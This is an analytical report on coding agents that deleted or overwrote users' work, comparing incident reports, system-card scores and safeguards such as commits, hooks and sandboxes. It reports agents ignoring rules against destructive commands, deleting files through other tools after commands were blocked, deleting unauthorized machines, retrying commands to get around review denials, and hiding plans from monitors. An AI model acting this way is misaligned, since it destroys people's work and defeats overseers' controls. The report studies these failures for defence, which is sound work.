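It is less clear whether the model or the harness was responsible. The reporter had not seen GPT-5.2 do this in Codex and suspected a change in Cursor's instructions to the model. Cursor's support staff had not seen it before. But the earlier thread describes much the same behaviour in OpenAI's own harness, so Cursor's instructions are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

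An agent can also overwrite current work with an outdated copy of the project. In *Codex overwrote months of my local project work* (July 2026), a user gave Codex a link to a public repository, warned that its code was outdated, and asked whether Codex could "update from that / use it". Codex copied the old repository over the local project, which contained months of newer work. The user had no backup and found nothing useful in the reflog, the stash, dangling objects, the editor's Timeline or the disk.

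Codex may have replaced the project's `.git` folder along with the files, which would explain why the user could not recover anything from Git, though the user does not mention this. The request was ambiguous, but the warning about outdated code should have ruled out replacing the newer version. Codex was running in a mode that asks for approval only when it detects a potentially unsafe action.

### Eight losses compared

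The table records the same five facts for each case. R51 and R252 were both costly, but their one-line descriptions leave out the task.

| Case | Task | Point in the workflow | Command | Newest surviving copy | Recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex, R143 | Make a pull request | Cleanup before the pull request | `git restore` | Last staged or committed version | Not stated |
| Cursor, interface changes | Make a pull request from some of the changes | Cleanup before the pull request | Not identified | Last commit, for the deleted changes | None reported; the user built a different solution |
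| Cursor, bibliography | Commit some files and leave others out | Cleanup before a commit | `git restore` | Last commit | None of the new entries |
| Antigravity, three source files | Edit code | Undoing its own edit | `git checkout` | Last staged or committed version, perhaps also the session log | Not stated |
| Claude Code, R51 | Not stated | Not stated | `git stash drop` | Perhaps the dropped stash, until Git pruned it | None; three days of work lost |
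| Gemini CLI, R252 | Not stated | Not stated | `git clean` and `git reset --hard` | Last commit | None reported; 11.5 hours of work deleted |
| Codex, outdated repository | Update from or use an older repository | Editing | Copying the old repository over the project | The public repository, months old | None |
| Gemini CLI, `.git.bak` | Repair a submodule | Cleanup after the repair | `rm -rf` | ZFS snapshot | The commit history |

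The 13 clear reports of discarded work from the earlier recount, together with seven of the forum threads above, can show which situation is most common. The seven exclude the threads about the editor's own stash bug and the outdated repository, because in neither case did an agent discard work with a Git command.

Five of these 20 reports involve preparing a commit, pull request or push: R17, R143, the interface changes, the bibliography and the remote server. Four involve collisions with a user or another agent: R43, R155 and the two threads about reverting other people's edits. Three involve rollbacks: the Antigravity checkout, Prejsnar's case and probably R251, in which Gemini CLI made unauthorized changes and then ran a destructive checkout. The other eight do not give enough detail to classify.

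Cleanup before a commit is therefore the most common category, but only by a small margin, and the eight unclear reports could easily change the order. The categories also overlap. Cleanup would have seven of the 20 if it included the two threads about reverted edits, though one of those threads describes attempts to revert rather than a confirmed loss. Prejsnar's case could also be counted as a collision instead of a rollback.

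Separate folders for each worker would have prevented most of the collisions, but they would not have saved the bibliography, because the agent was doing what the user had asked in the user's own folder.

### Written rules against these commands

Many users try to prevent such losses with a file of standing instructions, such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, which the harness adds to the model's input. R51's user had prohibited `git stash drop` in `CLAUDE.md`, but Claude Code ran it anyway and later wrote that when it focuses on a problem, it tends to "skip the step of checking the rules". R142's user had banned Git commands in `agents.md`, but Codex still ran a reset.

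Unfollowed instructions contributed to 56 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied. The model ignored an instruction in 38 of them, and an instruction was lost when the conversation was condensed in 28, with some reports involving both. A more obedient model would help with ignored instructions but not with lost ones.

Like the other counts of public reports, these figures don't show how often rules fail. Cursor's support staff recommend rules as a partial measure. In the bibliography thread, they called a rule "not a guarantee" but expected it to make destructive commands less likely.

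A rule can also give an agent information that Git lacks. The instructions in Clawdis' *docs(agents): forbid git stash without consent* prohibit creating, applying or dropping stashes unless the project's owner asks. They also tell the agent to assume that other agents may be working in the repository. Unlike a list of banned commands, this assumption gives the agent a reason to leave unfamiliar changes alone.

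A stronger option is for the harness to block the command, even if the model tries to run it. yurukusa's *Three Claude Code data-loss incidents from destructive git in fourteen days* counts three reports to Anthropic between 25 April and 8 May 2026. In June, Anthropic announced that Claude Code's auto mode, in which the agent works with fewer approval prompts, would block `git reset --hard`, `git checkout -- .`, `git clean -fd` and `git stash drop` unless the user had asked to discard local work. The announcement does not name `git restore .`, which has the same effect as `git checkout -- .`, though the four commands may only be examples.

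Blocking specific commands does not always prevent deletion. In R132, Codex's harness blocked `rm` and `git reset`, but the agent deleted files through Python and its own editing tool instead. In R246, a user had configured Gemini CLI to refuse certain commands, but a bug in command-name matching let the agent delete Git branches anyway.

Even a harness's own undo function can discard uncommitted work. Codex's `/undo` used to run `git restore` with an option that also reset the staging area, so undoing the agent's edits could wipe changes the user had staged. *Fix* (GalaxyDetective, 2025) removed that option.

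### The advice to commit first

Cursor's support staff told the user who had asked for the interface changes that the request was "totally valid", and called the destructive Git commands in the bibliography thread a known issue. They advised turning off Auto-Run or requiring approval for terminal commands. After Prejsnar's report, they also recommended a hook, a small script that checks each command before the harness runs it and can block destructive ones. For parallel agents, they suggested giving each task its own worktree, a separate folder attached to the same repository.

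The most consistent advice in these threads was to save the work in Git before the agent starts. That advice is sound, but two suggestions in the thread about the interface changes would not have worked as written.

One precaution was to run `git checkout -b backup-<date>` before asking the agent to do anything with Git. This creates a new branch at the current commit, but it doesn't save uncommitted changes. They stay in the folder and can still be discarded until someone commits them.

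The other was to find the state before the agent's commit in the reflog and restore it with `git checkout <hash> -- .`. The reflog leads only to commits, so it could not recover uncommitted changes. The checkout would also overwrite any remaining uncommitted edits to files that exist in the old commit. Cursor's alternative, creating a branch from the old commit, is safer because it leaves the files unchanged.

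Another suggestion is to run `git stash` first. This saves the work but takes the changes out of the folder, so the agent can't use them until someone applies the stash. It also leaves out untracked files unless the user adds `-u`, and an agent can drop the stash, as R51 shows.

Committing before the agent starts avoids most of these problems. In the website project, the developer could run `git add -A` and `git commit -m "before agent"` to save `search.py`, `results.html` and `synonyms.txt`. A hard reset or `git restore .` right after that would have nothing to discard. If the agent later moved the branch to an older commit, the developer could still find this one in the reflog. The developer can remove the commit later with `git reset --soft HEAD~1`, which keeps the files as they are. The commit would not include the ignored `.env` file, and `git clean -fdx` would still delete it, so the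 developer would need to copy ignored files elsewhere.

The advice also works only if the user remembers it before every risky request, which is why some tools now commit automatically. Prejsnar instead wanted the agent to stop before starting a large change in a folder with uncommitted work, and to ask whether to commit, stash, create a branch or proceed.

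## What laboratories measured about destructive actions

In October 2025, users complained that Codex reverted edits it had not made. OpenAI saw a similar tendency in its own runs and described it two months later in a system card, the report on safety tests that a laboratory publishes with a new model. The *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) reports that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during the task. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) repeats the observation.

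This is better evidence about *p*, the chance of a wrong destructive step at a given moment, than a collection of bug reports, because it doesn't depend on which users report problems. But it shows only that the destructive actions became more likely, since neither card states by how much.

In both cards, OpenAI also warns that simple-sounding requests such as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can involve dangerous commands, including `rm -rf` and `git reset --hard`. It describes the risk without measuring how often such requests go wrong.

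### Training with a simulated user

OpenAI trained GPT-5.2-Codex, and later GPT-5.3-Codex, to leave the user's edits alone. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. While the agent worked on a coding task, a second model played the user and made conflicting edits. The agent earned a reward if it did not revert those edits during the attempt.

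In the website project, for example, the agent might be rewriting `search.py` when the simulated user renames a function in the same file, causing the agent's tests to fail. Running `git checkout -- search.py` would remove the unexpected change, but the agent would also lose the reward.

Rewarding an agent for not reverting edits doesn't teach it how to resolve the conflict. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI therefore added instructions to Codex's command-line program that tell the model to ask the user about conflicting edits before continuing. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested and released its earlier models with extra cautious prompting, so their scores reflect the prompts as well as the training.

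### Scores for keeping the user's edits

To check the training, OpenAI built an evaluation that gives the model a coding task and inserts user changes and data into its working environment. The insertions are adversarial, presumably placed where the model is likely to overwrite them. The avoidance score measures how well the model leaves them intact, and a perfect score is 1. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares four models, and the GPT-5.6 card adds three more and a stricter score that also requires a correct solution.

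| Model | Avoidance, April 2026 | Avoidance, July 2026 | Avoidance and correct solution, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | – | – |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 0.73 | 0.32 |

The April comparison starts with a model that already had the new training, so it doesn't measure how much the first round helped. GPT-5.5 has two scores because OpenAI retested it in July. The company notes that such scores can change between versions of a model.

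Sol is the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, and OpenAI describes its avoidance score as slightly below GPT-5.5's. If the scores are shares of runs, Sol overwrote something in 17% of them and GPT-5.5 in 12%, about 40% more failures for Sol. OpenAI doesn't report the number of runs or a margin of error for these scores, so the gap could be due to chance. Chance could easily produce a gap this size with 100 runs per model, but would be unlikely to with 1,000.

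Part of the drop may come from the prompts. OpenAI trained the GPT-5.6 models to avoid overwriting without the extra cautious prompting and also made them more autonomous. The scores don't separate the effects of these two changes.

Sol and GPT-5.5 tie on the stricter score, which counts runs that both solved the task and kept the user's edits. Sol overwrote the edits more often, but when it kept them, it solved the task in about 53% of runs, compared with 50% for GPT-5.5. A user with an hour of unsaved edits would probably prefer GPT-5.5 because it overwrote edits less often.

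### Reverting only the agent's own changes

Preserving the user's edits is harder when the agent must also undo its own. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI writes that destructive actions can be particularly common in "deletion-inducing tasks", such as reverting files and cleaning up, when users or other agents are changing the same workspace. OpenAI trained its agents to revert their own changes after working for a long time, while protecting simulated user work. It then tested four models on long, difficult records of such tasks.

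| Model | Perfect reversion | User work preserved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

OpenAI doesn't define the two scores. Their names suggest that the first counts runs in which the agent undid exactly its own changes, and the second counts runs in which the user's edits survived.

GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 at avoiding overwrites during ordinary coding tasks, but only 0.08 at preserving user work when it had to revert changes. It scored higher than GPT-5.2-Codex on the first test but lower on the second. Learning not to revert the user's edits while coding apparently did not carry over to requests to undo something.

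That is the strongest hint in these cards that the stage of the task affects *p*, but the two tests also differ in other ways. The reversion test uses long, deliberately difficult sessions, in which an agent might lose user edits whatever it was asked to do.

Most of GPT-5.5's improvement over GPT-5.4 Thinking came from undoing its own work more completely. Its score for preserving the user's work rose only from 0.53 to 0.57. If these scores are shares of runs, GPT-5.5 still lost user work in 43% of the hard cases. Git doesn't record who made uncommitted changes, so the agent has to work out which lines are its own and remove only those.

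### Three virtual machines

OpenAI also estimates how often a new model would misbehave if the company's employees used it for coding. It takes records of real sessions, cuts each one off at some point, and has the old and new models continue from there. Another model simulates the results of their tool calls, using the state of the code at the time, so the agents can't delete anything real. A monitor reads each continuation, including the model's written reasoning, and rates any misbehaviour from 0 to 4.

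Severity 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Examples include deleting data from cloud storage without asking, disabling monitoring systems, and uploading sensitive data to unapproved services, so the rates cover more than deletion.

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Thinking both reached severity 3 in 0.01% of cases. Nearly all of GPT-5.5's misbehaviour was mild, but it more often treated existing work as its own, despite having the best avoidance score in the April comparison. This mistake causes many of the reverted edits that users report.

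Sol took severity 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, both in the simulation and in actual use inside the company, though OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low. The company suspects that Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings is part of the reason, and finds that system prompts demanding sustained persistence can make the effect stronger. (Prejsnar had given Cursor's agent a similar instruction.)

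In one published example, an OpenAI employee authorized Sol to delete three remote virtual machines, which OpenAI refers to as 1, 2 and 3. Sol could not find those names in the group of machines it searched, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, without asking. It killed active processes and forcibly removed worktrees. Later it acknowledged that this might have destroyed uncommitted work on machine 6, and it stopped after the user objected.

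By default, Git won't remove a worktree that contains modified or untracked files unless the force option is used. If Sol used Git's own command for the forced removal, it bypassed a check that protects uncommitted work. The last commit probably survived, since a worktree's commits are stored in the repository it belongs to.

The user gave Sol permission to delete three particular machines, and Sol treated this as permission to delete any three. This initial error had little to do with when the last checkpoint was.

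OpenAI found that Sol described planned deletions and reversions more explicitly in its reasoning than GPT-5.5 did, which gave a monitor stronger evidence. A harness could save a copy of the data whenever a monitor detects such a plan. This trigger would be unreliable, though, because GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model, is less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning.

### The July 2026 deletions

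Within days of the GPT-5.6 release, users reported losing files. According to Slashdot, the investor Matt Shumer wrote that Sol had "just accidentally deleted almost all" of the files on his Mac. A few days later, the software engineer Bruno Lemos reported that the same model had deleted his entire production database.

After OpenAI looked into "a handful of reports", Codex team lead Thibault Sottiaux gave a statement, quoted by Willison, that describes the mix-up mentioned earlier. The agent tried to redefine `HOME`, the variable for the user's home folder, and then deleted the real folder. This happened most often when the agent had full access and ran without a sandbox or auto-review, which has a second model check risky commands before they run.

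Programs often store settings and caches in the home folder, so testers commonly point `HOME` somewhere else to avoid disturbing the user's files. Sottiaux did not publish the commands, but the mistake may have happened this way. Suppose the agent runs `HOME=/tmp/test ./run-tests`, which changes the variable for that command only. If the agent later runs `rm -rf "$HOME"` to remove the temporary folder, the shell fills in the path of the user's real home folder, and the command deletes that instead.

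Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* fits this reconstruction, since it places the error in temporary cleanup commands. The agent would have made the wrong assumption during setup and deleted the files during cleanup. That supports the suspicion about cleanup, but committing first would not have helped much, because a developer's projects and their `.git` folders usually sit inside the home folder.

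The explanation does not seem to cover Lemos's case, because deleting a home folder does not normally delete a production database on a server. Sottiaux said "most commonly", which allows for other causes. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* changed this to "almost always", a stronger claim.

| Case | Task | Point in the workflow | Command | Newest surviving copy | Recovered |
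| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sol, three virtual machines | Delete three named machines | Requested cleanup | Forced removal of worktrees | Probably the last commit | Not stated |
| Codex, home folders | Not stated | Probably removing a temporary folder | Deletion of `$HOME` | Pushed commits or a separate backup, if any | Not stated |
| Sol, Lemos's database | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

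*Directory Change Triggered Failure* reports that in July OpenAI planned to update its system instructions and give users stronger guidance on safer permission settings. According to Daily News, OpenAI's later measures were instructions not to reuse system variables such as `HOME`, better automated checks for high-risk deletion commands, and more reinforcement learning against destructive behaviour.

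The automated checks seem the most dependable of these measures, because they can stop a command even when the model treats it as harmless. They still depend on the model not working around a refusal. In a later OpenAI test that began just after auto-review denied a request, Sol tried to get around the denial in 5% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, mostly by retrying a similar command. None of the reported measures saves a copy of the data before deletion.

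The overwriting test was unlikely to predict this failure, because it measures how an agent treats someone's edits. Here the agent was mistaken about which folder a variable referred to.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) measures agents' destructive actions in simulated office applications, such as email, web browsing and project management. OpenAI deliberately made the tasks easy to get wrong, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources, but every task had a safe way to finish.

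The company ran the test with and without a confirmation policy, which is instructions that tell the agent when it must stop and get the user's approval.

| Destructive actions | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the confirmation policy | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| With the policy, the default for users | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

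These rates can't be compared with the earlier avoidance scores, because deleting something in an office application is a different problem from overwriting code, but they show that written instructions can work well. Adding the policy eliminated all observed destructive actions by the three GPT-5.6 models, although Sol still had some other harmful outcome, such as an unauthorized purchase or message, in 8% of cases. This result is more encouraging than the bug reports about ignored rules in `CLAUDE.md`, which include only failures.

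OpenAI also repeated its simulation of internal coding work with 54,218 tasks. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above (0.063%) and Sol received 73 (0.135%). Sol's rate is not comparable to the 0.01% reported for GPT-5.5 in April, because OpenAI had since expanded the categories of misbehaviour from 6 to 11 and the sessions came from different periods.

Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, so it may have behaved better than it would outside a test. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity 3 flags than Sol. The four examples of Astra's flagged behaviour involve misused credentials, bypassed safeguards and excessive permissions, but not deletion.

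GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model released later that month, improved less. It had 42 flags at severity 3 or above in 50,319 tasks, compared with 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Anthropic's category of reckless actions

Anthropic groups destructive actions with other kinds of overreach. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of what Anthropic reported about Claude Mythos Preview, identifies the main alignment concern as dangerous, destructive or deceptive actions taken to achieve a goal the user set. Anthropic calls an action reckless when it ignores a stated or common-sense safety constraint. Sol's choice of three substitute machines would fit this definition well.

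According to the summary, Mythos Preview is both Anthropic's best-aligned model and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. A more capable model can do more harm when it misbehaves and use methods that are harder for people to follow, and people have an incentive to supervise it less. Less supervision could also lengthen the unprotected interval if nobody commits the work between steps. But the category is too broad to reveal much about deletion, and its definition doesn't consider whether a copy exists.

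### What the tests hold fixed

None of these evaluations compares the same task with and without a usable checkpoint, or the same hazard at different stages of a task. Two tests in the Astra card come close to the second comparison. Both involve dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, which run on Astra and may handle many requests in a row.

The first test changes something partway through a task, for example by withdrawing a permission. Dots responded acceptably in 45 of 49 episodes, including all 17 with an explicit change of permission. OpenAI considers the intended limits somewhat ambiguous in the other four episodes. The results show that Dots usually notices such a change, but the test has no matching episodes with the change at the start or end of the task for comparison.

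The second test varies the length of the session. Each episode has a first task, five or ten related tasks in between, and a final task. The agent has to work out what each task permits. OpenAI flagged moderate overreach in 8.6% of samples with five tasks in between and 19.7% with ten.

An agent has more chances to go wrong in a longer session. If every task carried the same risk, a rate of 8.6% over seven tasks would rise to about 14% over twelve. The observed rate is higher, which suggests that the risk per task grew as the session went on, though the difference could be due to chance. But these were violations such as carrying information between unrelated tasks or editing a shared document, and nobody has shown that mistaken deletions follow the same pattern.

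Zhong and colleagues gave agents snapshots in 11 tasks with hidden side effects, and the agents corrected themselves in 8. This measures recovery, not how often agents make such mistakes.

OpenAI's first result is the most useful for timing. The only trigger OpenAI has identified for destructive actions is the presence of someone else's edits. Edits that a user makes during an agent's task are usually uncommitted, so this trigger tends to appear when there is unsaved work to lose. This gives some support to the claim that agents err more often when work is unprotected, but the support is limited because the trigger doesn't depend on how much work is unsaved. A single line that the user typed a minute ago could trigger a destructive action, while eight hours of the agent's own uncommitted code might not.

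Committing an edit may protect it in two ways. Once the user has committed it, `git status` no longer lists it as a stray change, so the agent has less reason to revert it. If the agent runs `git restore` anyway, the edit survives. A commit would therefore lower *p* as well as *w*, the work at risk, but OpenAI's tests do not show whether committing actually makes the agent less likely to revert an edit.

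A direct test would need four versions of the same project. The user's edit would be committed in two of them and uncommitted in the other two. In each pair, the agent would continue coding in one version and tidy up in the other. Each version would need roughly 770 runs to reliably distinguish a failure rate of 12% from one of 17%, the gap between GPT-5.5 and Sol.

OpenAI's simulations could provide an easier first look because they already use the state of the code when each session was cut off, which may show what was uncommitted. Severe cases are too rare to use, since Astra had only 34 severe flags of all kinds. Milder flags appeared in 13.6% of Astra's tasks, and sorting the ones that involve discarded work by the age of the last commit might reveal a pattern.

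## Files deleted during cleanup and during routine editing

No one has run a controlled test, but individual cases can show why no copy existed when files were deleted. Two of the cases below began with cleanup. Google's Antigravity emptied a drive while clearing a cache, and Claude Code deleted 48,218 files while replacing an old test copy. In the other two, Claude deleted a law professor's teaching files during a page-numbering job, and a Swedish television production lost a finished season, a loss first attributed to an AI agent.

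### A cache and a whole drive

In late 2025, an Antigravity user wrote on Reddit that the agent had wiped their D: drive after they asked it to clear a project's cache. A cache holds files that a program can rebuild, so deleting one is normally harmless. By the agent's account, it ran `rmdir`, the Windows command for removing folders, on the top level of the drive instead of the cache folder. The command's `/s` option deletes everything inside a folder, and `/q` skips the confirmation prompt. Files deleted this way don't go to the Recycle Bin. The user tried recovery software, but it did not bring back pictures and videos.

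The suspected cause is a path with spaces in it and misplaced quotation marks. A command interpreter splits a command at the spaces, so a path like `D:\my site\cache` needs quotation marks around it. This gets harder when one interpreter passes the command to another. Windows has two, PowerShell and the older `cmd`, with different rules. Many programming languages use `\"` for a quotation mark inside quoted text, and an agent may write a command the same way:

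`cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"D:\my site\cache\""`

In PowerShell, a backslash doesn't have that meaning, so the quoted text ends right after the first `\`. `cmd` may then receive an instruction to remove `\`, followed by fragments of the intended path. A lone `\` means the root of the current drive. This command is an illustration, not the one from the user's log, but it shows how a request to delete one folder can become a request to delete everything on the drive.

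*Cursor wiped ~300GB from my system after a simple cache cleanup request* describes a similar accident. The user suspects that incorrect quoting and a mix of PowerShell and `cmd` caused it, again with `rmdir /s /q`. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a second user asked Codex to delete unnecessary files in the project folder. Codex deleted 700 GB across the C: drive, and the user noticed only when "permission denied" errors appeared.

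Saw_Moe reports in *Claude deleted my one week work!* that Antigravity tried to remove a conflicting folder named `[id]` and deleted the whole web application around it. The command had been running for more than 16 minutes, so there was time to interrupt it.

Nested quotation marks cause the same problem on Linux. The CyberSec Guru describes a case at the Mythic Society, which runs a project to preserve Bengaluru's inscriptions digitally. Its director asked Claude Code to clear an application cache. The agent wrote a command to search one level of one folder for subfolders with "ache" in their names. Anyone asked to approve it would have seen a narrow search, but a quoting error made it delete files across the system.

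On macOS and Linux, the shell replaces an unquoted `~` with the path of the user's home folder. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* recounts a November 2025 bug report in which Claude Code mistakenly created a folder named `~` and later tried to delete it with `rm -rf ~`. The shell passed the path of the real home folder to `rm` instead. `rm -rf ./~` would have removed the intended folder.

The next month, Willison (2025) quoted Claude's diagnosis of a wiped Mac, which identified the command responsible as `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The owner had asked Claude to clean up packages in an old repository, according to Campfyre's *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, a repost of the owner's account. The first three names look like project folders, so the fourth may have been meant as another stray folder called `~`, though the owner's account doesn't confirm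 or rule this out.

In most of these cases, the agent was probably right that what it meant to delete was disposable, but its command deleted files it hadn't meant to delete. Asking whether anyone needed a cache, or saving a copy of the cache first, would not have protected those other files.

### A test copy that opened onto the original

InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) describes a developer who was using Claude Code to fix software that analyses historical data on stock options. The agent was supposed to copy the files it needed, repair and test the copies, and leave the working files alone. Ten repairs went well, but the eleventh destroyed the project. The agent's last job was to rebuild the test copy, which the developer called the mirror.

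*«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account of what went wrong. An existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a replacement that would delete the old mirror first. The mirror contained 614 directory junctions.

A directory junction is an entry in a Windows folder that looks like an ordinary subfolder but points to another folder on the disk. Suppose `C:\mirror\prices` is a junction to `C:\project\prices`. Both paths lead to the same single set of files. Removing the junction itself removes only the second path, but deleting `C:\mirror\prices\2019.csv` deletes the project's own file.

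A script that deletes a folder tree usually opens each subfolder, deletes what it finds there, and then removes the empty folder. To be safe, it has to check whether a subfolder is a junction and, if so, remove the link without opening it. According to the developer's analysis, the agent's script instead left the junctions in place and erased the files in the folders they linked to.

The script deleted 55,550 files, according to its log. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, and the developer believes the other 48,218 were the live project. The script deleted more than 450 live files a second, too fast for anyone to step in. The agent wrote to the developer, "Craig, stop and read this. I broke something", only after the script had finished.

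All the articles about the incident rely on one Reddit post, which the developer or a moderator has since removed. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* uses the word "allegedly", and Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* also says the agent generated the script itself, but its source is the same developer.

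The explanation is technically plausible, though, and the hazard is older than coding agents. In *git clean -fdx deletes tracked files*, Ardill (2017) suggested that Git's handling of junctions might explain why a cleanup command had deleted files it should have kept. The page for cc-safe-setup, yurukusa's set of safeguards for Claude Code, lists an earlier incident in which the agent followed a junction and deleted an entire user folder.

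The developer's precaution sounded reasonable, since the agent was only supposed to change a copy. But the mirror's junctions led to the original files instead of holding copies of them. The files the mirror did hold were presumably out of date, since it needed rebuilding, and the script was meant to delete them first. The mirror therefore failed both conditions for a usable checkpoint, because it didn't cover much of the data and didn't survive the destructive step.

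Local commits did not protect the files either, because the deletion reached `.git`. InternetUA reports that Git's index, the staging area's list of files, survived but the stored contents did not, so Git could still list thousands of filenames but could not restore the files. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the history as unrecoverable. The developer admitted to having no current copy on a remote server. A commit made one minute before the cleanup would probably have been lost too, but pushing it to a remote server would have saved everything in it.

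The agent could also have rebuilt the mirror without deleting anything, by renaming the old folder, building the new mirror beside it and leaving the old one for the developer to remove. Renaming a folder doesn't affect the files its junctions lead to.

A sandbox might also have helped if it had allowed changes only inside the mirror and checked where each path really led. Antipov points out that Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't run on Windows without WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux inside Windows.

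### Page numbers and a missing syllabus

William Baude, a constitutional law scholar at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old class notes and went to lunch. Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026) reproduces the message he found when he came back. Before he had noticed anything missing, Claude told him it had deleted the final syllabus for autumn 2026, which he was using that term, and all the 2023 class notes in the top level of the folder. It asked whether he could restore the files through Dropbox or wanted it to attempt a recovery.

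Baude recovered everything through Dropbox. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* confirms this, but neither account specifies which feature he used. Dropbox can restore an earlier version of an existing file or recover a deleted one. Recovering deleted files would be the obvious choice here, so "version history" may be a loose description of what he did.

The command is also unknown, so the case is hard to classify. Changing page numbers doesn't require deleting anything. According to its message, Claude found a wrong page reference but did not manage to change the notes. Agents that edit Word documents sometimes convert them, work on the converted files and remove the leftovers. If that happened here, the files disappeared in a cleanup step that Baude never asked for. That could explain the loss of a whole series of notes from one folder level, but so could a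 badly written command of some other kind.

### When a synchronized folder works as a checkpoint

Programmers usually commit their work to Git, but most other people save over the same file without recording earlier versions. A folder synchronized with an online service may be the only checkpoint they have. They are also starting to use agents on files that are not normally kept in Git. Docker describes how Nick Davidov, the founder of a venture capital firm, let Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general-purpose agent, organize his wife's desktop. He gave it permission to delete only temporary Office files, but it deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos, between 15,000 and 27,000 files.

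One big advantage of a synchronized folder over commits is that nobody has to remember to save a copy. The service's program uploads each file soon after it changes. Baude's notes from 2023 had presumably been on Dropbox's servers for years, and the syllabus since he last saved it. His unprotected interval was close to zero even though he took no precautions before lunch.

But synchronization copies deletions too. When a file disappears from the folder, the program reports this to the server, and the file is removed from the online folder and the user's other computers, often within a short time. The user can still recover it if the server separately stores deleted files and earlier versions. A service that doesn't keep these, or a homemade script that makes a second drive match the first, spreads the deletion and leaves nothing to restore.

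A service that keeps deleted files does so only for a limited time, so the user has to notice the loss before that time runs out. Users are more likely to notice too late with notes they open once a year than with a syllabus they use daily. The service doesn't protect files outside the synchronized folder or changes made while the program was paused or offline. An agent that works only through the local folder normally can't permanently delete the stored copies, but one that controls a browser signed in to the account might be able to.

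A computer that was switched off during the deletion still has the old files. Its owner can disconnect it from the network before starting it, so that the deletion doesn't sync, and then copy the files.

The mirror in the 48,218-file case had a similar weakness. A junction and a synchronized folder both look like a second copy to the user, but deleting files in one place also deletes them in the other. Dropbox, unlike the junction, had kept the old files somewhere the agent wasn't working.

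### The television season

*TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) relayed a claim from the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet on 14 October 2026. Unnamed sources told the newspaper that a production company gave an AI agent access to the server holding a finished season of *The Challenge*, a reality competition. They said the agent then deleted the whole project, many hundreds of days of work, about a month before the premiere. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" but said it knew nothing about an AI.

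Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) already treated the claim as disputed that day. TV4 then investigated and concluded that human error had deleted the show and that no AI was involved, according to Priestley's *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (2026). No outlet established what the agent's task was supposed to be. In *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, Tom's Hardware guesses that it was file management, reasoning that the agent must have had permission to handle files.

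TV4's conclusion is better evidence than the original claim. It comes from an investigation and a named executive, and "human error" doesn't make TV4 look much better than a faulty tool would. Some doubt remains because TV4 has not published logs, but this case shouldn't count as a deletion by an agent.

Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*, reports that the show needed a full re-edit because a backup failed. TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, also blamed the backup, but no public account explains the failure. The backup may not have run, may have left out the edit, or may have been unreadable. Any of these problems can go unnoticed until someone first tries to restore the files.

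The raw footage survived, so editors can cut the season again, but the premiere has moved to 2027. Editing programs usually store the cuts in project files that are much smaller than the footage. If that was true here, a copy of the lost work would have taken up much less space than a copy of the footage.

### Does the explanation hold outside cleanup?

The two main cleanup cases suggest that when someone asks an agent to clear a cache or replace an old copy, neither the user nor the agent saves anything first because the target sounds disposable. One report on the wiped drive also mentions the `SafeToAutoRun` flag. Users and agents can make the same assumption about cloud servers, as in the cleanup that destroyed a production database at DataTalks.Club, an online data community.

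| Case | Task | Point in the workflow | Command | Newest surviving copy | Recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Antigravity, D: drive | Clear a project cache | Requested cleanup | `rmdir`, on the drive's root | Any copy on another drive | Not pictures or videos, with recovery software |
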